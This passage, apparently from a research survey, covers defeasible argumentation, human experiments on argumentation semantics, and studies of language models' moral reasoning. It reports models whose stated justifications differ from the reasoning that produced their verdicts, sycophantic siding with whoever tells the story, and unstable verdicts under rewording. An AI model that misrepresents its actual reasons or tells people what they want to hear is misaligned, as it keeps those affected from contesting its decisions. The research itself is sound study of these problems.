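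Exceptions to exceptions raise a similar difficulty. Horty has argued that defeating an exception does not always restore the original rule. For example, Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, but new employees tend to have less than half a million. If the new employees in one department are an exception to the second rule, it does not follow that they are millionaires. In *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, Prakken agrees about the example but would keep the logic and add explicit clauses stating that a new employee is not a normal employee. Prakken argues that whether the original rule should return depends on the domain, the kind of knowledge involved and the context. This is sensible engineering, but it gives the particularist another example of a judgement that someone must make case by case.

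If any fact could be a reason in a suitable context, as particularists hold, a promise seems to have no more moral importance than the colour of someone's shoes. Some particularists therefore distinguish default reasons, which count unless something interferes, from facts that count only in special circumstances. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing this distinction either are implausible or fail to prevent this "flattening" of the moral landscape. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, considers the suggestion that default reasons depend on what is normal, which need not be what happens most often. Promises could then be default reasons even in a society of swindlers. Vayrynen concludes that default reasons alone cannot support particularism, since its opponents can accept them too. A default rule is a natural way to represent a default reason.

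The logical claim therefore fails, because general rules can represent reasons that appear, disappear, weaken, or switch between supporting and opposing an action. The practical claim still holds for any machine that has to act on a finished list. It is not specific to formal methods, since a person who relied on a finished list would make the same mistakes. Whether it applies to a given machine depends on whether that machine can add to its list when it needs to.

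Alcaraz and colleagues present learning from cases as an alternative to hand-written rules, whose designers must foresee every way in which context might matter. But their algorithm learns weights only for facts that an expert has already put in the graph. If the training cases included some promises obtained by fraud, correctly judged not to bind, and nobody had recorded the fraud, the data would contain identical promises with different verdicts. The algorithm could fit them only by adjusting the weights of other facts, and might give less weight to promises in general, including those obtained honestly.

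The contractualist framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues has a more general test of relevance, since it counts any fact as relevant if the fact's score on some value reaches the threshold for that value. If it is given the scores, it could pick out a relevant fact that no rule names. But it is better suited to finding reasons than disablers. It might treat Carla's lie as a violation of honesty that counts against lending the car, when the lie's main effect is to cancel the promise.

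In Horty's work on precedent, a decision establishes that the reasons on the winning side outweighed those present on the losing side. A later court must respect that ranking, but may decide differently if the new case contains a further relevant fact. Courts can therefore add exceptions as cases arise instead of listing them in advance. A lawyer still has to point out the new fact, and is usually paid by a client to look for it.

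Open-ended critical questions bring some of this context into a machine's deliberation. A designer can add "Is there anything else about how this promise came about that might cancel it?" to the usual questions about promises. The question has no fixed list of answers, and a protocol can let Hal, a bystander or another program reply. This works best when someone who knows the facts also has an interest in revealing them, but Carla, who knows about the fraud, has good reason to keep quiet. The machine also needs a rule for when to stop asking, or it will not act in time.

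Lawyers and philosophers have written a great deal about when promises fail to bind, so a language model trained on that writing can readily list exceptions such as fraud, duress and incapacity. Spotting an unfamiliar exception in a particular case is harder, and common tests of models' values provide little evidence that models can do it. The research group RIET Lab distinguishes asking what a model tends to prioritise from asking whether it can identify the morally relevant features of a situation, apply a theory's principles to them and justify a judgement that fits the context. The group surveyed benchmarks and found that they focus heavily on the first question, and that researchers often present the results as evidence about the second.

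A model that proposes exceptions freely also creates the opposite risk. If Hal would rather keep his car, he can ask the model why his promise might not count, and it will probably give him several reasons. A formal system can show him what would follow if one of them were true and who would have to prove it, but he would still have to call the hospital to find out whether Carla has an appointment.

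## Whether people judge arguments as the formal models predict

A formal model could represent everything that Hal and Carla say and still judge their arguments in a way that neither of them would. Dung wrote that his theory "captures naturally the way humans argue", but he reported no observations of how people argue. Researchers have since tested such claims by giving people short texts, asking which arguments they accept, and comparing their answers with the predictions of a semantics. *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (2017) calls the results of several such studies "far from conclusive".

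### Objections that someone has answered

The simplest prediction is about reinstatement. If a third argument defeats an argument's only attacker, the original argument should be exactly as acceptable as if nobody had attacked it. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this on 20 people they approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one example, the original argument is that Mary does not limit her phone use, so she has a large phone bill. The attacking argument is that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit her phone use. The argument that defeats it is that she is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder.

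Participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six sets of arguments, the average was 5.9 when they saw the first argument alone, 4.0 when they also saw the attacker, and 5.2 when they saw the reply too. These changes are in the directions that the semantics predicts, but the reply restored less than two-thirds of the drop.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the experiment with 130 people, of whom 103 finished. The average rating was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the reply. One of their eight sets of arguments was moral. The first argument in it was that animals have a right to be left unharmed, so we should ban animal testing. The second was that animals are very unlike humans, so they have no such right. The third was that animals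 resemble us in body and behaviour, so they are not so unlike us. Ratings for this set did not stand out from those for the other sets.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that people can think of objections to almost any argument but hold them back in an experiment until the experimenter raises one. If so, showing all three arguments at once should prevent the loss of confidence. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tried this with a second group, whose average was 5.12, no higher than before. A third group first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a car will halt if its battery is not working. This raised confidence at both stages but did not close the gap between them.

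People may instead have had a different graph in mind. In one example, the first argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working, and the second is that the battery is working because it is new. The researchers drew a single arrow from the second argument to the first, but the two contradict each other, so a reader may take each to attack the other. On that reading, the first argument is only defensible, even after the reply, and the semantics predicts a lower rating. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people read such examples this way.

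Whatever the cause, Rahwan and colleagues suggest that persuasive programs may do better to avoid topics that could raise an objection, even one they can answer. A machine that has to justify its decisions should not follow this advice. If it decides that Hal may take Carla's insulin, she is entitled to know that it considered the danger to her.

### Which semantics comes closest

All the standard semantics agree about simple reinstatement, but they disagree about floating arguments, as in the dispute over who should pay for the insulin. Rahwan and colleagues tested this pattern in a second study, with 47 participants. The first argument is that Cody does not fly, so he cannot escape by flying. A second argument, that Cody is a bird and so flies, attacks the first. Two replies attack the second argument, one saying that Cody is a rabbit and the other that he is a cat, and they exclude each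 other. Grounded semantics accepts none of the four arguments, while every preferred extension includes the first.

Confidence recovered about as much after the two conflicting replies as it did in a comparison group that saw a single reply. This held whether or not participants thought one of the two replies was better. The result favours the preferred semantics, but each group had only about two dozen people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Horty had earlier reported, without a formal survey, that most people he showed this kind of example to were suspicious of the conclusion.

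The technical report of *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes an experiment with larger graphs. In it, 61 students imagined searching for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. A typical argument was that Greg says Hans is untrustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well, so we should distrust Hans and dig there. The twelve graphs contained 60 arguments in total, and each student judged half the graphs. The students saw both the text and the graph, answered alone, discussed the arguments in small groups, and then gave a final answer of accept, reject or undecided.

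One of the six semantics in the comparison, CF2, treats loops of attacks differently from the preferred semantics. Suppose Greg accuses Hans of lying, Hans accuses Irina, and Irina accuses Greg. All three also accuse Jenny, who accuses Karl. The grounded and preferred semantics accept nobody's argument, because none of the three in the loop can answer their own accuser. CF2 first selects a largest possible set of arguments from the loop that do not attack each other, here just one, and then evaluates the arguments outside the loop. Whichever argument it selects defeats Jenny's, so Karl's belongs to every extension.

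The table gives the percentage of final answers that each semantics predicted correctly. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| | All 61 students | 49 who mostly followed rules common to all six semantics | 27 of those 49 who sometimes departed from grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
| Grounded | 75.0 | 82.8 | 73.1 |
| Preferred | 68.4 | 75.2 | 73.7 |

Grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so students could match it just by ticking "undecided" whenever they were unsure. Cramer and Guillaume think 22 students did roughly this, while the other 27 used a more demanding strategy that CF2 predicts best. The comparison with grounded semantics in the last column is not quite fair, because Cramer and Guillaume selected those 27 students for departing from it. This selection does not explain why CF2 also did better than the preferred semantics.

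CF2 failed on one graph, containing a loop of six attacks. In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) responded with a new semantics based partly on these experiments and partly on two new principles that no earlier semantics satisfied together. CF2 follows human judgement closely, but in ASPIC+, a framework for structured argumentation, it can accept the premises of a strict rule without accepting the rule's conclusion. Cramer and Guillaume leave this problem to future research.

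### What people add to the text

The treasure island was meant to keep the students' general knowledge out of their answers. An earlier experiment shows how such knowledge can affect answers. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, gave 161 people one text each about the weather, politics, a used car or a romantic relationship. In the basic version, two speakers contradict each other and there is a reason to trust the second more. The formal system, which can also represent arguments about preferences, accepts the second speaker's claim. A longer version adds an argument that offsets that reason, so the system does not decide between the two claims. In the longer political text, for instance, an expert produces a document to refute a politician's claim that a region would be poorer if it became independent, and the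 moderator then mentions newer research that disputes the document.

| Subject | Basic version: sided with the second speaker, as predicted | Longer version: could not decide, as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

Cerutti and colleagues conclude that most people agreed with the formal system in both versions. Their percentages correspond to 48 of 77 people for the basic version but only 40 of 84 for the longer one, where the predicted answer was the most common but fell short of a majority. The main exception is the romance text, where 48 per cent sided with the first speaker when the text included the further argument. This may be because the subject is personal, or because the further argument attacked the preference differently from those in the other texts.

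The basic texts about the car and the romance had the same logical form, but readers differed on whether the second speaker was more trustworthy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the typical answer was 6.5 for the car text and 2 for the romance text. Over two-thirds of the romance readers still sided with the second speaker. They gave the verdict the model predicts while mostly rejecting the preference that produces it in the model, so counting verdicts overstates how well the model describes their reasoning.

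People may also disagree about which arguments attack which. For *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) recruited 69 people to judge two dialogues about flu vaccines and collected 40 sets of responses to each. In the first dialogue, one speaker says that hospital staff do not need flu shots. The other replies that staff are often exposed to the virus, so it would be good for them to have the shots. Polberg and Hunter intended the reply as an attack, but at the first step, 18 people saw it as a reason against the opening statement and another 18 saw it as a reason in favor.

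Some of this was probably confusion about the task, since most people later called the reply an attack. But one participant agreed with both statements, explaining that staff should not be required to have the shots, although having them would be beneficial. This sensibly distinguishes what is good from what others may demand, and a modeller who drew an arrow between the two statements would have missed the distinction.

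At every step of this dialogue, at most half the participants identified all the intended attacks, and at the last step only 30 per cent did. Participants also relied on their own beliefs, including false ones, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. Few changed sides as the arguments came in. Thirty of the 40 rejected the opening statement throughout, and seven accepted it throughout.

### Adding support and probabilities

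Polberg and Hunter take these results as evidence for three existing extensions of Dung's frameworks. One of these, bipolar frameworks, adds a relation of support. In the second dialogue, a speaker says that the children's vaccine contains no mercury compounds, then adds that it contains only the virus, stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics. About three-quarters of responses treated the second statement as support for the first. A Dung graph can represent such support only as defence.

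A graph that includes both support and attack needs rules for how the two interact. Suppose a bank statement supports the claim that Carla has money, and that claim attacks the argument that she will die if Hal takes her insulin. Under one common rule, the bank statement also attacks that argument.

The constellation approach deals with uncertainty about the graph. A modeller gives each possible graph a probability, and the probability that an argument is acceptable is the sum of the probabilities of the graphs in which a chosen semantics accepts it. In the flu dialogue, 18 of 40 people initially saw an attack on the statement that staff do not need shots. If the modeller treats that share as a probability, the statement is *out* with probability 0.45 and *in* with probability 0.55. Yet at least 30 of the 40 disagreed with the statement. The calculation describes which graph people may have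 in mind, but they can reject a statement for reasons that are in none of the graphs.

The epistemic approach instead assigns each argument a probability for how strongly someone believes it, and a probability above 0.5 counts as belief. This fits the data better than three labels do, because most participants used four or more of the seven available levels of agreement. The modeller can then impose rules one at a time. Participants usually obeyed the rule against believing both an argument and its attacker. Every standard semantics requires them to believe an argument to which they have seen no objection, but they did this less reliably. Polberg and Hunter attribute this partly to objections that participants had but did not mention.

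Prakken, in *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, objects that the experiment compared graphs that include support with graphs that lack it, and with no other models. Structured models such as ASPIC+ have always represented support within an argument, as the link between its premises and conclusion. The statement about stabilisers could be a premise of an argument that the vaccine contains no mercury. Prakken also reports that Cohen and colleagues compared four kinds of support found in ASPIC+ with three theories of support between whole arguments, and found that only one pair matched fully.

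Adding support relations to a model does not guarantee better predictions either. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Rosenfeld and Kraus modelled everyday examples with both support and attack, and participants still did not judge the arguments as the model predicted. The mismatch may again come from how the graph was drawn. Rosenfeld and Kraus treated "we can't afford an SUV" as a one-way attack on "we should buy an SUV", but a reader could take the two as opposing recommendations that attack each other. In a 2016 paper, they predicted how people would argue and used those predictions to choose which arguments to offer them in a discussion.

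### Whether the people or the model should change

A mismatch counts against a descriptive model, but defenders of a normative one can reply that people make mistakes. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people reason poorly about probabilities, yet few conclude from this that probability theory is wrong. Some answers in the treasure study also look like mistakes. About 13 per cent broke rules that all six semantics share, such as the rule that anyone who accepts an argument must reject whatever it attacks.

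This reply is less convincing when the semantics give different answers, because formalists often choose between them by asking which answer to an example is more intuitive. Rahwan and colleagues argue that experiments can usefully supplement the researchers' own intuitions. Prakken distrusts both logicians' and the public's intuitions as a test of abstract models. He would instead check whether such a model agrees with more concrete theories that have independent support. He thinks experiments can show whether a theory uses concepts that come naturally to people, but not whether its verdicts are correct.

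Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, propose a test that does not depend on surveys. It comes from economics, where a rational chooser's preference between two options does not change when a third is added and the chooser declines it. Suppose that argument *a* attacks argument *b*, so an agent accepts *a*. A second agent then adds an argument *c*, which attacks *a* and is attacked by *b*. Under many semantics the first agent now accepts nothing, so it has stopped accepting *a* because of an argument it does not accept. Most semantics fail this test, and CF2 passes a weak version of it.

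People often fail such tests themselves. Kampik and Nieves describe a study in a grocery shop where a cheap brand of baked beans had 19 per cent of sales. When the shop also offered a smaller can of the same brand at the same price, hardly anybody bought it, but the original can's share rose to 33 per cent. That looks irrational, but it is less clear that an agent should ignore *c*, which is an objection to *a* and not just another option. If *c* is the argument that Carla may die, an agent that cannot settle whether this is true has a reason to reconsider, even though it does not accept *c*.

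The comparison with probability theory is also weaker in ethics. Someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which is a reason to favour the theory over that person's judgement. There is no comparable demonstration that Hal may take the insulin. Many philosophers test moral principles partly against people's considered judgements about cases. So if people still reject a verdict after examining the arguments, that is some evidence against it, though a hasty rating on a seven-point scale is much weaker evidence.

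The results also matter for a machine that must justify itself to people. People can follow an explanation and change their minds, so the machine does not have to reach the verdicts they would have reached unaided. But Carla has to be able to see why one argument counts against another, and in the flu study many people did not see the attacks that the researchers intended. For this purpose, agreeing with her about which arguments attack which matters more than choosing between CF2 and the preferred semantics.

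Very little of this evidence concerns moral argument. Apart from the set about animal testing, the arguments are mostly about matters such as phone bills, weather forecasts and buried treasure. Even the dialogue about hospital staff is mainly a dispute about how flu spreads and what the vaccine does. The experimenters reasonably avoided subjects on which people already hold views, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the attacks. Toulmin and Perelman would reply that what people already know and value is a large part of what makes a moral argument good or bad. To test that claim, experimenters would have to vary the values at stake while keeping the graph fixed. Cerutti and colleagues came closest to doing this. When they moved the same pattern of argument from a used car to a romance, readers' trust in the second speaker fell sharply.

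## Whether better arguments mean better moral judgement in language models

Experiments with people can show whether a semantics predicts their verdicts. Language models allow a different test because they argue fluently about almost any moral question, and researchers can rate their arguments, reword the question and check whether the verdict changes. If well-formed argument is a reliable sign of sound judgement, models that argue better should also judge better, and training a model to argue better should improve its judgement.

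### Performance and competence

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms come from linguistics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Noam Chomsky contrasted what speakers know of their language with how they use it on a particular occasion.

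Suppose two programs both tell Hal that he may take Carla's insulin. One reaches this answer because he will otherwise die, and would answer differently if he had a spare dose at home. The other reproduces what people usually write about stealing medicine in an emergency, and would give the same answer in either case. Both perform well, but only the first is competent. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling such programs apart the facsimile problem. A language model's design does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer.

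UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, reports recommendations for testing models' moral judgement. The questions should be new, because models have already absorbed the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. Testers should also vary the details. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable if you are planning a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when told about the party. Its answer should stay the same whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday, since the day makes no moral difference.

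Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, found that most evaluations instead focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that test scenarios tend to highlight the morally relevant facts, which leaves the model less to work out. They also object that few tests check whether a model notices that it needs more information, as Hal does about Carla's finances.

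### Critical questions for nine models

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, use Walton's critical questions to probe for a facsimile. If a model has only copied the surface of an argument, its defence should collapse when someone challenges the individual steps. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas in which neither option is clearly better, and put each answer through four phases:

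1. The model gives its verdict in its own words. The researchers collect both the reasoning that came before the verdict and the justification that the model offers for it.
2. A judge, itself a language model, picks the argumentation scheme that best fits each text. It then rewrites the scheme's critical questions to mention the people and stakes in the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
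4. Two judges score the answers on criteria from Govier's textbook on argument: whether the premises are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They score each answer from 1 to 3, and then the defence as a whole.

A defence fails if it gets the lowest score on any criterion. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, and people settled the rest. High agreement is expected even by chance, because most defences pass. Two judges who each failed defences at random at the overall rate of 18.2 per cent would agree about 70 per cent of the time.

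Most models defended themselves well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 each failed about half the time and together accounted for 67.8 per cent of the failures. Most failures were due to insufficient grounds, and hardly any defence was irrelevant. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, according to which the argument collapses when challenged, is false for these dilemmas.

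The defences with poor grounds were about as long as the strong ones but contained more hedging. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" appeared 13.4 times per thousand words in them, compared with 8.8 times in the strong ones. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their position in only 2.1 per cent of cases. They usually kept the verdict but qualified it.

It is unclear whether this is a fault. If a critic asks whether Carla can replace the insulin, and the model replies that Hal may take it provided she probably can, the model has narrowed its claim for a good reason. The scoring does not distinguish this from evasion, as Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a concession is legitimate when the speaker is justifying a decision to someone it affects, as in the discussions Habermas had in mind. A model that never concedes could therefore score better than one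 that narrows its claim in response to a good objection.

### Reasoning one way and justifying another

Models often justified a verdict with a different kind of argument, or scheme, from the one they had used to reach it. The scheme changed in 20 to 42 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. The scheme that links an action to a goal and a value was the most common throughout, but its share fell from about 72 per cent of the reasoning to 67 per cent of the justifications, while the share of argument from consequences rose from about 8 to 16 per cent.

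Some of these changes may be classification errors, because Claude alone assigned the schemes, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found that language models confuse similar ones. But random errors would not explain why the justifications moved towards consequences in particular. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) used a different method and reports the same tendency on trolley problems, where reasoning before the answer appealed more to moral rules and explanations afterwards appealed more to outcomes.

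Anyone who wants to contest a decision needs to know the actual reason for it. Suppose a machine decides that Hal need not pay because he was entitled to save himself, but tells Carla that payment would leave him destitute. She could prove that he has savings without challenging the reason that decided the case.

Henselmans and colleagues also found that models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their public justifications. Across all models pooled, the gap was no more than 0.037 on any criterion, each scored from 0 to 1. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had to paste the reasoning back into the conversation to question a model about it. This gave the model more material to draw on than when it defended the justification alone.

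The researchers could not always see a model's original reasoning. Anthropic and Google supply only summaries of their models' reasoning, which can misrepresent it, and OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's, so the researchers had to leave that model out of the comparison. Even a complete transcript may omit what produced the answer. The study therefore shows that two texts by the same model often contain different arguments, but it does not show which text, if either, explains the verdict.

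### Good defences of unstable verdicts

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), the same team tested whether the nine models' verdicts are consistent. Each model acts as a software agent that must make one choice. In one scenario, it monitors a chemical leak at an industrial site. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions require a manager's approval. The researchers wrote the scenario in five ways, without changing any relevant fact, at each of five levels of severity, from a contained leak to one that threatens a school. They ran each of the 25 versions 100 times, and did the same for two other scenarios, one about selling an upgrade to a confused pensioner and one about disclosing a bank's data policy.

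They combine four measures into a score for coherence:

- Stability is high if rewording the scenario leaves the model's rate of choosing each option unchanged.
- Monotonicity is high if the rate moves in only one direction, or stays put, as the stakes rise.
- Decisiveness is high if the model makes the same choice nearly every time. If it takes an action in a proportion *p* of runs, its decisiveness is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the levels of severity. A model that acts half the time scores 0, and one that acts 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64.
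- Pareto viability comes from extra versions in which everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it. A model that always picks that option scores 1, and one that picks at random scores 0.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four measures, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The table sets the average coherence score beside the results of the critical questions:

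| Model | Quality of defence (0 to 1) | Defences that failed | Coherence of verdicts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.75 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.67 |
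| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.68 |

GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best, but its verdicts were the least coherent. At one level of severity, rewording a scenario changed how often GPT-5.4 took the action by 97 percentage points. The largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points, and eight of the nine models changed by more than 50 points in at least one case. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between quality of defence and coherence is about zero. Leaving out GPT-5.4 raises it to about 0.4, so nine models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated. The results do show that a model can be very good at defending a verdict it would have reversed if the question had been worded differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and these results may not hold for them.

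A model can be coherent without having sound judgement. On the bank's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details and Kimi K2.6 usually withheld them, yet both scored about 0.8 for coherence. Several models scored almost perfectly on the chemical leak by following the engineer's request every time, however serious the leak was. Libert and colleagues accept that training models to raise this score might make them rigid. Claude already showed some of this rigidity when it kept disclosing the bank's details even after the legal team said the documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online.

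### Rewarding a model for arguing well

A more direct test is to train a model to argue better and see whether its judgement improves. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, did this with Gemma-4 4B, a small model. The researchers took dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and used a logic program to check that each was a real conflict, meaning that the character could fulfil either duty in the circumstances but not both. The program could not determine which duty mattered more. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed.

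For each dilemma, the researchers told the model to argue from one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or Kant's. The model wrote eight answers and compared every pair for logic, rhetoric and reasonableness. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a penalty for being longer than the others.

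Before training, the researchers compared the model's choices with people's ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. When the order of the two arguments did not change its choice, the model chose the one people preferred 78.5 per cent of the time. Agreement was much higher when people strongly preferred one argument, and barely better than chance when their preference was weak.

They then tested the trained model on other people's benchmarks. The last column of the table shows what happened when they left the model untrained and gave it four carefully chosen examples in the prompt:

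| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Reply to a request for advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

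Training made the model firmer and more direct, but no wiser. Siding with whoever tells the story is a form of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. A sycophantic model would tell Hal that he was right to take the insulin and tell Carla that he was wrong. Training left the model's sycophancy almost unchanged. It also made the model more likely to accept a questionable description of the problem, and slightly worse at fables.

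The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the premises that are easiest to obtain, which are those in the user's question. A formal semantics likewise works from any false premise that its user supplies.

The model also used "must" and "should" more, and "because" and "though" less. Of all the features the researchers measured, "must" and "should" had the strongest link with reward, so the judge's scores for argument quality partly reflected a confident tone. This casts some doubt on the scores that Henselmans and colleagues report, since defences full of "might" and "could" did badly there. However, they used larger judges from other companies, and tone may affect those judges' scores less.

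The evidence has several limits. The researchers trained one small model, once in each version, and never tried a separate judge. The trained model itself scored the framing test. When a larger model rescored the same replies, the share that accepted the user's framing rose from 54.3 per cent before training to 58.6 per cent after. The two sets of scores differ widely in level, but both show a rise. Choosing the moral of a fable is also partly a test of reading. However, the results on order and sycophancy need no judge, and they are enough to show the main contrast. Two further versions of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also rewarded the model's preliminary reasoning, produced a similar gain in consistency and more sycophancy.

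### The language of mature reasoning

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, propose that models have learned the style of mature moral reasoning without its substance, which they call moral ventriloquism. They rely on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At stages 1 and 2 people appeal to punishment and self-interest, at 3 and 4 to social expectations and rules, and at 5 and 6 to abstract principles. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's own, in which Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all of which newer models have overtaken. A language model then assigned each of more than 600 answers to a stage:

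| Stage | Answers from models | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The models' answers fell into the top two stages 86 per cent of the time. Larger models scored only slightly higher, and asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Each model also stayed at about the same stage across dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues infer that the models produce a fixed style and do not respond to the problem.

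The figures show that models write about morality in terms of principles, but not that they do so without moral reasoning. Moral philosophers would probably produce a similar distribution, and someone who appeals to principle about both a broken promise and a runaway trolley may still be reasoning about the particulars of each case. The human figures are also doubtful. Kasat and colleagues attribute them partly to the Moral Machine study, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not measure Kohlberg's stages. Their figures for how far each model departs from the human pattern are also inconsistent, ranging from 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and all above 0.60 in another.

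Their more interesting claim is that some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, justify their choices at stage 5 or 6 but choose actions typical of stage 3 or 4. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage may think that Heinz should steal the drug or that he should not, so it is hard to say what a stage 4 action would be.

Kasat and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity. Companies train models to give answers that raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of appeals to rights and dignity, which the top stages also describe. As a partial check, they point to a model trained mainly for programming, which used fewer moral terms and, they say, scored lower than comparable general models. But their table gives this model an average stage of 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the similarly sized Qwen3-32B's 5.00, so the check supports only the difference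 in vocabulary.

### The case for the models

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that sceptics have underestimated the models by testing them badly. Lazar had also co-written the sceptical survey *Beyond Verdicts*. Zhu and Lazar re-examine *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for which professional philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma. Strong models had met only about 60 to 75 per cent of these criteria.

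Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task of listing the criteria, because a short answer can leave out considerations that a model could identify. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' criteria, while the models' ordinary answers covered only 68 to 72 per cent.

The models' lists also contained points the philosophers had missed. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in a model's list and 2,542 found only in the philosophers'. About four-fifths of the difference comes from points about framing the problem sensibly, giving practical advice and admitting uncertainty. The counts were almost equal for consequences and the duties of particular roles, but models raised more points about rights, duties and autonomy, by 397 to 237.

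Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should be general enough for most good answers to meet. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the rewrites. The average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The new criteria, which one of the tested models wrote, make the test fairer but may also make it too easy. In Hal's case, a demanding criterion might require an answer to explain how Carla's finances affect what he owes her, while a more general one might only require the answer to consider her finances, which a model could do in passing. Under the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, just below Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Either small models reason about morality almost as well as large ones, or the criteria no longer detect the difference.

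Even so, this is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter. It is compatible with the instability that Libert and colleagues found, because a model can list every relevant reason while the wording of the question still determines which reasons prevail. Zhu and Lazar say that their method cannot check whether a recommendation follows from the analysis, and that their results do not show whether models judge for the right reasons.

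### Testing without an answer key

Researchers in all these studies lack an agreed list of right answers, which they would have in arithmetic. Some therefore use a reference answer that is open to dispute, such as a philosopher's criteria or the accepted moral of a fable. Others measure the quality of the argument or the consistency of the choices instead of judging the verdict, but someone with bigoted views could also score well on both measures.

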